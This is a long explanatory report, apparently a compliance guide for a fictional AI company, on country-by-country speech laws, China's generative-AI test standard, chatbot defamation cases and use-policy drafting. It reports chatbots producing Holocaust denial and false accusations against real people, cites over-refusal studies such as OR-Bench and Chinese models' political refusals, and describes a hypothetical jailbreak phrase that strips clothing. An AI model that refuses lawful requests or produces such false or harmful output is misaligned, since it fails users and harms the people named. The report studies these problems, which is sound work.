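Offshore sites are a harder problem than missing paperwork. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and classed 50 members, 46 of them women, as depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. That total is based partly on search records for pages that may never have contained an image. The researchers found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. They also found 22 members on "gateway" sites, which put links to undressing tools next to a politician's biography or portrait.

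According to Shultz and colleagues, most of this harm occurs on small, often offshore sites. The sites' owners may ignore an EU fine, so the ban will probably change Marlpit's behaviour more than theirs. To limit access to undressing apps, the European Commission sent requests for information on 2 December 2026 to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about such apps on their services. It used the Digital Services Act because the new bans in Article 5 don't mention app stores or search engines.

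## Speech that is a crime in some countries and lawful in others

Marlpit's text assistant needs more specific rules than its photo editor. If it refuses to mock presidents because some countries punish that, users in countries where such mockery is lawful can't get help with it either.

### The same words under different laws

| Speech | Stricter laws | More permissive laws |
|---|---|---|
| Denying the Holocaust | France: up to a year in prison. Germany: up to five years | US: the Constitution protects it. England: no specific offence, though laws on offensive messages can apply |
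| Insulting a head of state | Turkey: up to four years. Thailand: up to 15 years for insulting the king | US: lawful. France: abolished its special offence in 2013 |
| Encouraging violence | England: a crime to glorify terrorism so that others may copy it, even recklessly | US: lawful unless the speaker aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to cause it |
| Owning instructions useful to terrorists | England: up to 15 years without a reasonable excuse | US: generally lawful |

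The inventory's single EU column can't show how the law on this kind of speech differs between member states. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish public denial of genocide in some circumstances, but each may limit the offence to denial that is threatening or likely to disturb public order. The lawyers therefore need notes on national law under the EU verdict, at least for France and Germany.

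Many of these offences also depend on publication. France punishes people who deny the Holocaust in public, but Marlpit's assistant normally answers one person in private. The risk grows if Marlpit opens a public gallery, or if an API customer connects the assistant to a social-media account that posts its answers without anyone checking them. A gallery would also bring Marlpit under the EU's rule that hosts must remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. The inventory should therefore record whether an answer goes to one person or to the public.

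The purpose of a request matters too. A teacher in Lyon might ask for the usual claims of Holocaust deniers with a rebuttal of each, and a novelist might need a convincing speech by a fascist who denies the Holocaust. A filter that blocks every mention of denial would stop both.

### Proceedings over Grok's posts

French prosecutors are now applying the denial law to a chatbot. Grok, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. In a widely shared French post, it wrote that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus. Davies (2026), in *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France*, reports that Grok corrected this in later posts, after the original had spread, and pointed to evidence that Zyklon B killed more than a million people there.

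Several French ministers reported Grok's posts to the Paris prosecutor, calling them "manifestly illicit", according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2025). Prosecutors were already investigating X over possible manipulation of its algorithms. According to a timeline from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they added the alleged Holocaust denial to the investigation in November 2025 and Grok's sexual deepfakes in January 2026. They searched X's French offices in February. X has denied the allegations and called the investigation politically motivated.

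On 7 May 2026, investigating judges took over the case. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can place them under formal investigation by issuing a warrant. The judges had apparently not done so by late August, since Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for Musk's formal investigation in a forthcoming book.

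The allegations remain unproven. In the one about denial, prosecutors allege complicity, which normally requires a person to have knowingly helped, so a court may have to decide what X's managers knew about a sentence written by an AI model. The more immediate concern for Marlpit is that prosecutors have named individuals as well as companies, and one of those individuals left the job in July 2025.

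On 9 July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's output after authorities said it had insulted religious values, President Tayyip Erdogan and Turkey's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities had identified about 50 posts and that a minister said Turkey would ban Grok altogether if necessary. Grok stayed accessible in Turkey. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) quotes a statement from Grok's account that its makers were working to remove inappropriate posts.

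In September 2025, another Turkish court went further and ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, citing national security and public order. X had not enforced the order when Bianet published *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. The order was still unenforced about a year later, according to *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group founded by exiled Turkish journalists.

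That article also lists at least 12 posts that courts blocked on security grounds between February 2025 and August 2026. The first four predate the July order that observers called Turkey's first, so that order may have been less new than it seemed. The 12 posts concerned allegations of favouritism in public hiring, stock-market manipulation, an irregular university appointment and fake diplomas, and none was about a military secret. A developer that follows such orders may be hiding true information about officials, and often can't check whether the information is true.

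### China's list of banned output

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services contain the most explicit list of things a chatbot must not write. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. Among other things, Article 4 bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the national image, promotes ethnic hatred or spreads false and harmful information.

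The Measures hold the provider responsible as the content's producer, so Marlpit would have difficulty shifting responsibility to the user who typed the prompt. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service, keep records and report to the authorities. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm. The regulator can arrange to have foreign services blocked if they don't comply.

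The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard with the number GB/T 45654-2025, turns these bans into tests. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Minimum keywords per risk | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values (8) | Subverting the state or socialist system; harming national security, interests or image; separatism or social instability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other illegal content | 200 | 50 |
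| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other discrimination | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations (5) | Infringing intellectual property; breaching business ethics; revealing trade secrets; monopolistic or unfair competition; other violations | None | 20 |
| Other people's rights (7) | Endangering health; using someone's likeness without permission; damaging reputation; damaging honour; invading privacy; misusing personal information; other rights | None | 20 |
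| Special services, such as medical advice (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; content too unreliable to help | None | 20 |

Under the standard's reference methods, a provider builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500 (200 for each of eight risks and 100 for each of nine others), so the provider has to choose at least 7,500 itself. Providers can use the keywords to filter training data and detect forbidden requests. They also have to tell users that repeated forbidden requests will lead to suspension.

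The provider then writes at least 2,000 questions to draw out the 31 risks. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and it updates all three question banks monthly. The questions to answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health. A model that avoids Chinese politics entirely would therefore fail, because it has to answer these questions without producing content that falls under any of the 31 risks.

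Assessors also check the training data. If more than 5% of a source's content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not train on that source. After filtering, people inspect at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98% must be clean. These checks could be harder for Marlpit to pass than the tests of its answers, because it assembled its data without China in mind. An archive of foreign news could easily exceed the 5% limit. The standard also requires consent, or another legal basis, for personal information in the training data, which is very difficult to show for text collected from the web.

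Suppose Marlpit puts its model through the four numerical tests of output:

| Test | Sample | Needed to pass | Marlpit's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People check answers for the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 900 clean answers (90%) | 914 (91.4%) | Pass |
| Software checks answers for the 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 900 clean answers (90%) | 931 (93.1%) | Pass |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 285 refusals (95%) | 288 (96%) | Pass |
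| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 15 refusals (5%) | 18 (6%) | Fail |

Marlpit fails the output assessment because a provider has to meet every condition. To pass, the model must answer three more of the harmless questions while answering at most three more of the forbidden ones. Chance also matters with samples this small. If Marlpit drew its 300 harmless questions from a very large bank, a model that refuses 6% of the questions in that bank would still pass more than a quarter of the time.

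Marlpit can't reach the 90% figure by adding a filter to the app, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's original output before any other processing. But the figure is very lenient when the failures are concentrated in one topic. If a bank of 2,000 questions has 50 on separatism, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. The model could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points, which a Chinese official would surely not see as a pass.

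"GB/T" marks a recommended standard, and the detailed test methods are in an appendix labelled "for reference". But the 90% requirement is in the main text, and the introduction links the standard to the filing and registration of services that can influence public opinion. A company that wants approval would be unwise to treat the standard as optional. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology produced an English translation in May 2026, and its editor doubts in a note whether the stricter measures are enforceable in such a competitive industry.

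Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added a provision on AI and raised fines to as much as 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious failures to stop banned information. The thresholds above come from the final standard, not the May 2024 draft, which is also available in English.

### How often models refuse lawful questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. Chinese models also gave more inaccurate answers, which a count of refusals doesn't include. These results may reflect deliberate censorship, but the models may also have never learned some of the answers because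 they were trained on censored text. The models tested are older than those on sale in December 2026.

Measured refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. In January 2025 Promptfoo, a company that makes testing software, published 1,360 prompts on 68 subjects that are sensitive in China, and DeepSeek's R1 refused about 85% of them. Promptfoo wrote the prompts to provoke refusals, so the figure is a poor guide to how often R1 refuses in ordinary use. The test is still useful for finding which subjects trigger a refusal. A developer that builds on another company's model should run such a test first, because it could otherwise inherit that company's political rules.

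Refusals also rise when developers make a model more cautious about harm in general. For *OR-Bench* (2025), Justin Cui and colleagues had language models rewrite harmful requests into 80,000 harmless prompts, in ten categories, that still sounded alarming. They picked out about 1,000 hard ones and added 600 harmful requests so that a model couldn't do well by agreeing to everything. Among the models they tested, those that refused more harmful requests mostly refused more harmless ones too. The correlation between the rankings by safety and by over-refusal was nearly 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

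That correlation was found among existing models and may not hold for new ones, so Marlpit may be able to do better. It would need pairs of similar questions for each subject and market. For example, it should pair the teacher's request for a rebuttal of Holocaust denial with a request for a leaflet promoting the denial, and count mistakes on both. China's 5% limit on refusing harmless questions is worth adopting, even for a company that rejects the accompanying list of risks.

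### False statements about real people

Defamation law varies as much as criminal law. In the US, a public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. In England, a claimant must show serious harm to reputation, and the publisher then usually has to prove that the statement is true.

In May 2025, OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI*, the best-known American case on defamation by AI. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled against Walters because ChatGPT had carried warnings about errors, the journalist had quickly realised that the claim was false, and Walters could show neither fault by OpenAI nor any loss. The ruling is less reassuring for AI developers if a reader believes a false claim and acts on it. For example, Wolf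 River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges in its suit against Google that customers left after an AI-written search summary falsely reported that the state was suing the company.

Other American cases ended without a ruling on who is responsible for a chatbot's words. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after its search engine's AI confused him with a convicted terrorist of nearly the same name, and in 2024 a court sent the dispute to private arbitration. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot's false claims that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI.

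A German court was much more willing to hold the developer responsible. In September 2025, the Hamburg regional court issued an interim injunction against xAI after Grok falsely claimed on X that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. The court attributed the claim to xAI. An interim injunction comes before a full trial, so it doesn't settle the law, but it can take only weeks to stop a company from repeating a statement.

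People can also challenge false statements about themselves under European data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. The privacy group noyb did this in March 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his sons. The invented story included real details, such as his home town. Noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to fine OpenAI and have it correct the model. A regulator can impose a fine even if Holmen can't prove that anyone believed the story.

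A disclaimer therefore helps Marlpit more in Georgia than in Hamburg. Marlpit should give people who aren't users a way to report false claims, and test whether its corrections hold when somebody rephrases the question. It shouldn't just block the person's name, because that affects everyone who shares the name, and a politician could use a name filter to keep accurate reporting out of a chatbot's answers. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped in mid-sentence whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", which OpenAI blamed on a tool that had flagged the name by mistake.

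### One rule, many rules or no service

Besides applying the strictest rule everywhere or varying its rules by country, a developer can stay out of a market.

| Response | Cost to the developer | Need for location data | Effect on users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worldwide rule | Lowest: one policy and one set of tests | None | Largest: a strict country's law limits everyone |
| Rules by country | Highest: legal research, tests and updates for each country | Heavy, and errors are unavoidable | Small, except for people placed in the wrong country |
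| Withdrawal | Lost income, plus the cost of keeping users out | Some | None, but local users lose the whole service |

Websites had difficulty locating their users before chatbots existed. In 2000, a French judge ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. Experts told the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked visitors to declare their nationality. Within two months, Yahoo had banned most such items worldwide, although it denied that the ruling was the reason.

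Address databases are much better now and usually get the country right for an ordinary home connection. They are less accurate when people use a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country. A foreign eSIM (a mobile plan that users download instead of inserting a card) can also make a phone appear to be abroad. Global Voices reports that Turkey ordered blocks on many eSIM providers in July 2025, a day after the Grok ruling. Errors occur in both directions. A student in Ankara may get the unrestricted assistant, while an American tourist there gets the restricted one.

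Marlpit has more trouble locating users of its API, because requests arrive from the customer's server, which may be in Ireland even if the user is in Lyon. Marlpit would have to require customers by contract to send the user's country with each request. Some customers will send the wrong country or none, so Marlpit needs a default.

The best choice depends on what the law forbids. Holocaust denial is false, so Marlpit can have its assistant refuse to assert it in any country while still explaining and rebutting it. Americans lose the assistant's help with speech that is lawful in their country, but they can still write it themselves. Marlpit can also have the assistant refuse to write recruitment material for terrorist groups in every country, because hardly anyone needs a chatbot for that and the harm could be serious.

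For insults to a president, rules by country are better, and they should be as narrow as the law allows. The forbidden text may be fair comment or true, and a worldwide ban would let the strictest government decide which jokes are allowed everywhere. Marlpit doesn't need a rule for Turkey because it isn't launching there. It can keep the app out of the Turkish app store and refuse accounts with Turkish billing addresses, accepting that a few people will still get in.

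For China, Marlpit would need a separate version with its own training data, keyword library and tests. Applying the 31 risks worldwide would prevent a British student from getting a frank answer about separatism. Filtering the existing model inside China wouldn't be enough, because the standard requires tests of the model's unprocessed output.

### Should a developer obey every local law?

The free-expression objection is that a company that follows every speech law helps governments censor. A court has to identify a post before blocking it, whereas training a model to avoid a subject blocks answers before anyone has asked a question. The Turkish lawyer Faruk Çayır makes this point in the Stockholm Center for Freedom article, warning that stopping AI systems from answering on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship. Users may not notice that an answer has been withheld,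 because a bland reply looks much like an honest one.

The objection also has support in international law. In 2011, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, criticised laws against insulting heads of state. It also said countries shouldn't punish opinions about historical facts. The first point would count against Turkey's insult law, and the second against France's denial law.

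Governments reply that a foreign company has no mandate to choose which laws apply to their citizens. The Paris prosecutors said they aimed to ensure that X "complies with French law, insofar as it operates within the national territory", according to Fortune (2026). A French parliament passed the denial law, and French voters can elect another to repeal it, but they can't vote out xAI. Companies also have a practical reason to comply, because local employees may face arrest if head office defies a court.

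The argument from sovereignty has limits, though. It supports French rules for France, but it gives France no claim over what an American reads in Ohio, and other states can decline to cooperate. Musk welcomed a report that US justice officials had refused to help the French investigators, according to CP24 (2026). The argument also supports a law that protects a minister's nephew as much as one that protects genocide survivors, so a developer can't use it to decide which laws deserve more than grudging compliance.

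The European Court of Human Rights offers Marlpit a more useful distinction. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), it rejected a complaint from a writer convicted of denying the Holocaust. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), it held that Turkey had violated a man's freedom of expression by convicting him of insulting the president in Facebook posts. Both countries are under the court's jurisdiction, so Marlpit wouldn't be imposing American values on Turkey by treating the two laws differently.

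Marlpit should comply with valid law where it chooses to operate, but only there and only as far as the law requires. When the assistant withholds an answer for legal reasons, it should tell the user so, unless the law forbids that. Marlpit should record every government demand, ask for its legal basis, and challenge any that look unlawful.

Besides withholding text, Marlpit would have to report users who break the law with its service under the Chinese Measures, and those users could include someone who asked for help writing a petition. Changing a filter later would not undo the consequences of such a report. Marlpit's managers should leave China out of the launch unless they are prepared to make those reports.

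## Writing the use policy

Marlpit's lawyers have given every row of the inventory a verdict for each market, from "prohibited" to "lawful". Marlpit now has to turn those verdicts into rules that a teenager can understand, an API customer can accept in a contract and the model can apply.

Users and the model need separate rules. Klyman distinguishes a use policy, which binds users, from a model behaviour policy, which determines how the model responds. Many developers, for example, train their models to be polite but don't forbid users to write rude text. A ban on digitally undressing people needs both kinds of rule.

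### From a verdict to a rule

Marlpit keeps an internal record for each rule, which can cover several rows of the inventory. The rule on undressing covers the classmate, the colleague and the neighbour:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Users may not undress a real person in a picture |
| Exceptions | None, even with the person's consent |
| Legal source | EU: Article 5, points (ba) and (bb). England: the offences of making and requesting fake intimate images, and section 66I. US: CSAM law and some state laws; otherwise Marlpit's own choice |
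| Who may grant an exemption | Nobody |
| Clause for API customers | The customer won't do this or allow its users to, and will report attempts within a day |
| Instruction for the model | Refuse any edit that would make a real person look nude or leave them in underwear; offer a different edit |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, a check on the request, a nudity check on the finished picture |
| Tests | Share of attempts that succeed; share of lawful swimwear edits that the safeguards block |
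| Owner | The head of the photo-editing team |

Recording each rule's legal source lets staff find the rules they need to revise when a law changes. The owner has to notice when a safeguard stops working. Some rules will have no technical safeguard. One example is the rule against scoring welfare claimants with data from an unrelated context, because the model may not be able to tell where the data came from. The record for such a rule should read "contract and complaints only", so that nobody assumes a filter exists.

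The model's instruction can depend only on what is in the request, the picture or the account. "Refuse if the user wants to humiliate someone" would achieve little, because few users state that intention. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of safety policies, written as prompts, that other developers can use to protect teenagers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) reports that they cover subjects such as dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay, and that OpenAI intends them only as a starting point. Marlpit should write its internal instructions as carefully as its public policy, since the instructions may leak, as Meta's internal chatbot standards did in 2025.

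A rule can also guide training and testing. Klyman notes that OpenAI removed some erotic content from GPT-4's training data because it violated the company's usage policies. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 refused harmless requests because it misclassified them as violations.

### "Illegal activity" or the act itself

Marlpit could write the undressing rule for users in two ways:

- **General:** "Do not use Marlpit for illegal activity."
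- **Named:** "Do not undress people. You may not make a real person appear nude, in underwear or in a sexual act, or remove clothing from someone who is already partly nude. This applies even if the person agreed and even if you never share the picture."

The general clause against illegal activity is short, covers acts that nobody thought to list, and doesn't need redrafting when the law changes. All 30 policies in Klyman's study had one. But the pupil with the classmate's photograph may think of the picture as a joke and not realize that "illegal activity" includes it. Marlpit's moderators would also have to know the law wherever he lives. In American states where privately making a fake nude of an adult is legal, the clause wouldn't forbid it.

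A general clause can also forbid too much. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans violating "any other applicable laws or regulations in your jurisdiction". Read literally, this would forbid a joke about the president in countries where insulting the president is a crime. If a developer has carefully limited its speech rules country by country, a clause like this could undo those limits by banning whatever local speech laws ban.

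The named clause is easier to follow and to test, but it can leave gaps. For example, a user might ask for a transparent dress and argue that the woman in the picture is still clothed. Marlpit should publish the named clause and keep the general one to cover those gaps. A moderator should have to record which law the user broke and get a lawyer's agreement before banning an account under the general clause alone.

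Large developers also combine a general ban with specific examples. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans "illegal or unlawful activity or content" and gives examples, including terrorism and the exploitation of children. Google rewrote its policy in December 2024 to name non-consensual intimate images and phishing. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* explains that the company was adding clearer examples and that the rules hadn't changed.

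### What developers banned in 2024

Other companies' policies are a useful check for missing rules. Klyman looked for restrictions in 30 developers' terms of service, then in the licence of each developer's main model, and then in any separate document that either made binding. He read each policy line by line and listed every distinct use it banned. This produced 127 categories and a grid showing which developers named each one as of April 2024.

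Misinformation and harassment were the most common prohibited categories, each appearing in 26 policies. Privacy violations, discrimination and child sexual abuse each appeared in 21. Only nine policies listed political content, eight medical advice and seven weapons. Anthropic's policy listed 69 categories, and the Technology Innovation Institute's listed six.

Klyman suggests that developers may have cared more about political and reputational risk than about harm, since more of them named misinformation than child abuse. The figures are weak evidence for this, because child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere and a general ban on illegal content already covers it. Most misinformation is lawful, so a developer has to name it to ban it.

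Klyman found much less information about enforcement. Of 14 developers that supplied information for transparency reports, ten gave general details of how they enforced their policies. Eight disclosed whether users could appeal enforcement decisions, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for them. Google reported taking no action under its generative AI policy.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared eight government documents from the EU, the US and China with 16 policies from nine companies. The researchers extracted every risk by hand, because language models might add risks that weren't in the documents, and then grouped similar risks. The result has four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories from top to bottom.

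The list of 314 categories is less exhaustive than its length suggests, because 42% of them are combinations. Sixty pair discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, and another 72 pair privacy violations with types of data. These combinations are useful for generating test questions, and *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turned the taxonomy into a safety test, but a policy with 314 rules would be unreadable.

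The gaps the researchers found are more useful to Marlpit. Only Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, explicitly banned non-consensual nudity. No company banned harms to workers such as excessive surveillance, although a White House executive order had warned against them. The AI Act's binding requirements also had gaps, covering only seven of the 45 categories at the third level, though the EU has since added its bans on intimate images and CSAM.

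The Chinese companies' policies followed their government's rules closely. DeepSeek and Baidu each covered more than 90% of the categories in China's Interim Measures, including "subverting state power". DeepSeek's policies also covered the largest share of the whole taxonomy. The researchers warn that some of this coverage amounts to censorship, so Marlpit shouldn't try to maximise coverage.

### What the policies ban now

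Several of these gaps have closed. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026, and Anthropic's current policy on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from a site that tracks companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older. The column for 2024 combines Klyman's counts with those from AIR 2024:

| Subject | 2024 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
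|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual intimate images | 1 of 9 companies | Banned | Banned, including tools for making them | Banned |
| Political campaigning | 9 of 30 | Banned | Only deception and disruption banned | Only misleading claims banned |
| Weapons | 7 of 30 | Banned | Banned | Not named |
| Eating disorders | 4 of 30 | Promotion banned | Promotion banned | Not named |
| Harms to workers | 0 of 9 companies | No inferring emotions at work; human review of high-stakes decisions | No inferring emotions; qualified person reviews decisions on hiring, pay and discipline | Human supervision of harmful decisions |

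The policies still differ on subjects where the law leaves a choice. OpenAI forbids inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, much as the AI Act does, but applies the ban worldwide. Anthropic's ban extends beyond those settings, so it would also forbid a call centre from detecting angry customers.

Developers now describe enforcement in more detail. Anthropic may warn users or slow, suspend or end their access. Google combines automated detection with human review, notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict repeat offenders, according to a help page that, like its policy, is titled *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. OpenAI and Google both allow appeals. But none of these documents includes the number of people banned or appeals that succeeded, so outsiders can't tell from them whether enforcement works.

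### Who may be exempt

Marlpit can make exceptions to its own rules, but if a rule repeats a law, Marlpit can allow only the exceptions in that law.

Google says it may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. This is humane, but a film-maker can't know in advance whether Google will agree. OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners after considering who they are, what they want to do, and which safeguards they will use. Each exception covers only that partner and that use, under the agreed conditions. Anthropic adjusts safeguards for users approved through its verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites researchers, government agencies and others who want to use Llama for a prohibited purpose to send a detailed request.

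Marlpit should use written exemptions like OpenAI's, with an end date and a signature from someone outside the sales team. For example, a hospital's skin clinic might want to adjust the lighting in patients' photographs, but the nudity check keeps blocking the edits. Marlpit could exempt the clinic's account from that check for pictures that already show bare skin, while the editor would still refuse to remove anyone's clothes.

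Exceptions can also make a rule harder to understand. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Usage policy update* that exceptions to its law-enforcement rules had sometimes left customers unsure what was allowed. It rewrote the rules in plainer language without changing what they banned.

Independent safety researchers are a difficult case because their tests look like attacks. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which fully exempted researchers from its use policy. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against this work. OpenAI's policy still bans "unsolicited safety testing".

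A total ban on outside testing would be a mistake for Marlpit. An outsider who discovers that "make this look like a summer photo" removes people's clothes has found a flaw the company needs to know about, but might not report it for fear of losing their account. Marlpit could publish a simple application form and promise not to ban approved testers who keep to agreed methods. It can't authorise anyone to make CSAM, however, because a company can't waive criminal law.

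### Passing the rules on to deployers

Someone who uses a dating app built on Marlpit's model may never see Marlpit's terms. Marlpit therefore has to bind the dating company, which then binds its users. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* contain a typical clause for a research tool, under which the customer "will not, and will not allow End Users to" use the tool for academic dishonesty.

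Marlpit's contract should also require the dating company to put the rules in its own terms of service and attach a code to each request, so that Marlpit can identify the account that sent a forbidden picture without learning the person's name. The company should have to report violations, accept immediate suspension for serious ones, and impose the same duties on anyone to whom it resells access.

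Each extra company between the developer and the user makes a use policy harder to enforce. Databricks, which hosts other developers' models, lists their licences and use policies in *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* and makes its customers responsible for complying with them. In 2024, Amazon's cloud service sold models from several developers, and Klyman found that Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on less than 60% of the 127 categories. Amazon would have needed to enforce several different sets of rules.

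In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead, according to the changelog in its usage policies. But since 20 November 2026, it has required prior approval for platforms that give others direct access to its models, though not for apps that only use a model to power their features. Marlpit should make the same distinction, because it can't easily see who is using its model through such a platform.

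Contracts can also shift liability to users. Klyman points out that Meta's Llama licences require users to cover claims against Meta that arise from their use of the model. With a similar clause, Marlpit may recover money from a large customer but not much from a schoolboy, and a regulator could still fine Marlpit. Some users also can't take responsibility. A promise not to ask a chatbot for help with self-harm won't protect a person who does ask, so Marlpit has to rely on its safeguards to protect them.

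### Licences for models that people download

A developer that publishes its model's weights (parameters) can't suspend anyone's access. It can try to control use through a copyright licence, which lets people copy and use the model if they accept certain conditions. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, for example, requires users to obey the law and follow a separate use policy. Other developers often reuse such licences, and Klyman reports that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face used the Llama 2 licence.

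Such a licence is hard to enforce. People run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do. It is also unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights, and without copyright the licence loses much of its legal basis. Even if the licence is valid, the developer may not be able to sue somebody who got the model from another user. When Klyman wrote about these licences, no court had ruled on enforcing their use restrictions.

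This may partly explain an odd result in Klyman's study. Developers that published their models' weights banned more uses on average (24.5) than those that didn't (20), possibly because a ban is easy to add when nobody expects to enforce it. The comparison is rough because it leaves out developers with no use policy, many of which publish their weights.

The restrictions still have some effect. Companies usually obey them, because their lawyers don't want to test the licence in court. Anonymous individuals are the most likely to ignore them, and also the most likely to make undressing apps.

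Meta has since released a model without these restrictions. Muse Glimmer, published in August 2026, can run on a powerful home computer and is covered by Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict use. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed this as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". In the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta strongly recommends that people who build on the model add their own safeguards. This advice isn't binding, but it may protect people almost as much as a ban that nobody enforces.

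If Marlpit ever published its photo editor, it should assume that people who wanted to misuse the editor would ignore the licence. So any safeguards would have to be in the model itself and be hard to remove.

### Judging a project by its context

GitHub, a site where programmers share code, bans projects that are designed for, promote or suggest using AI to make CSAM, non-consensual intimate images or violent extremist propaganda. It can't rely on a list of forbidden outputs because it hosts tools that other people run elsewhere. To decide whether a project breaks the rule, GitHub looks at how the developers configured and marketed it, what kind of help they give users, what the documentation contains, and which sites the project links to.

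Suppose two projects contain almost the same image-editing code. One has instructions for restoring old family photographs. The other links to a forum where people swap pictures of undressed celebrities, and its author answers questions about making skin look more realistic. GitHub could remove the second and keep the first, though a scan of the code might find no difference.

Marlpit can use this test on its API customers. A supposed fashion business might send requests that look harmless one at a time, while its advertisements promise to show "what's underneath". Marlpit should have someone check a new customer's website and app-store page before approving heavy use of the photo editor, and again after a complaint. The same check would help Marlpit under section 66I, where the circumstances also matter.

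However, weighing context takes time and judgement. The phrase "suggest in any way" could cover a researcher who publishes an undressing tool's code to help others detect its output, and two reviewers could disagree about that project. Klyman cites research showing that GitHub and Hugging Face have struggled to enforce their policies across thousands of models. But Marlpit will have far fewer API customers to check.

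### Private rules without public accountability

Klyman objects that companies write use policies alone, for hundreds of millions of people, and largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. A large customer can negotiate, but an individual has to accept the terms or leave. People with little influence can lose the most. Sex workers might face somewhat less harassment if they could use a chatbot to answer clients, but a ban on sexual content prevents this. A ban on drug-related content can obstruct charities that try to make drug use less dangerous.

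Companies can reply that they are entitled to decide what they sell and that dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. This is a good answer for Marlpit, which has many competitors. It is weaker for the few companies whose models power much of the market, since users can switch products and still be subject to the same company's rules.

Companies can also ban a use before the law does. Stability AI banned non-consensual nudity more than two years before the EU's ban took effect. But it was the only one of the nine companies to ban it explicitly, which suggests that the public can't count on companies to act first.

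Some developers have consulted the public. Anthropic surveyed Americans about how a language model should behave and used their answers in training. Klyman doubts that such efforts give companies enough legitimacy, and a survey would do little for sex workers or drug users if the majority disapproved of them.

Leaving the rules to governments has its own risks. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 because the company wouldn't drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An elected government can reasonably object to a supplier that limits its choices, but it can usually find another supplier or change the law, which a banned user can't do. The lack of accountability therefore seems most serious when a company acts against individuals.

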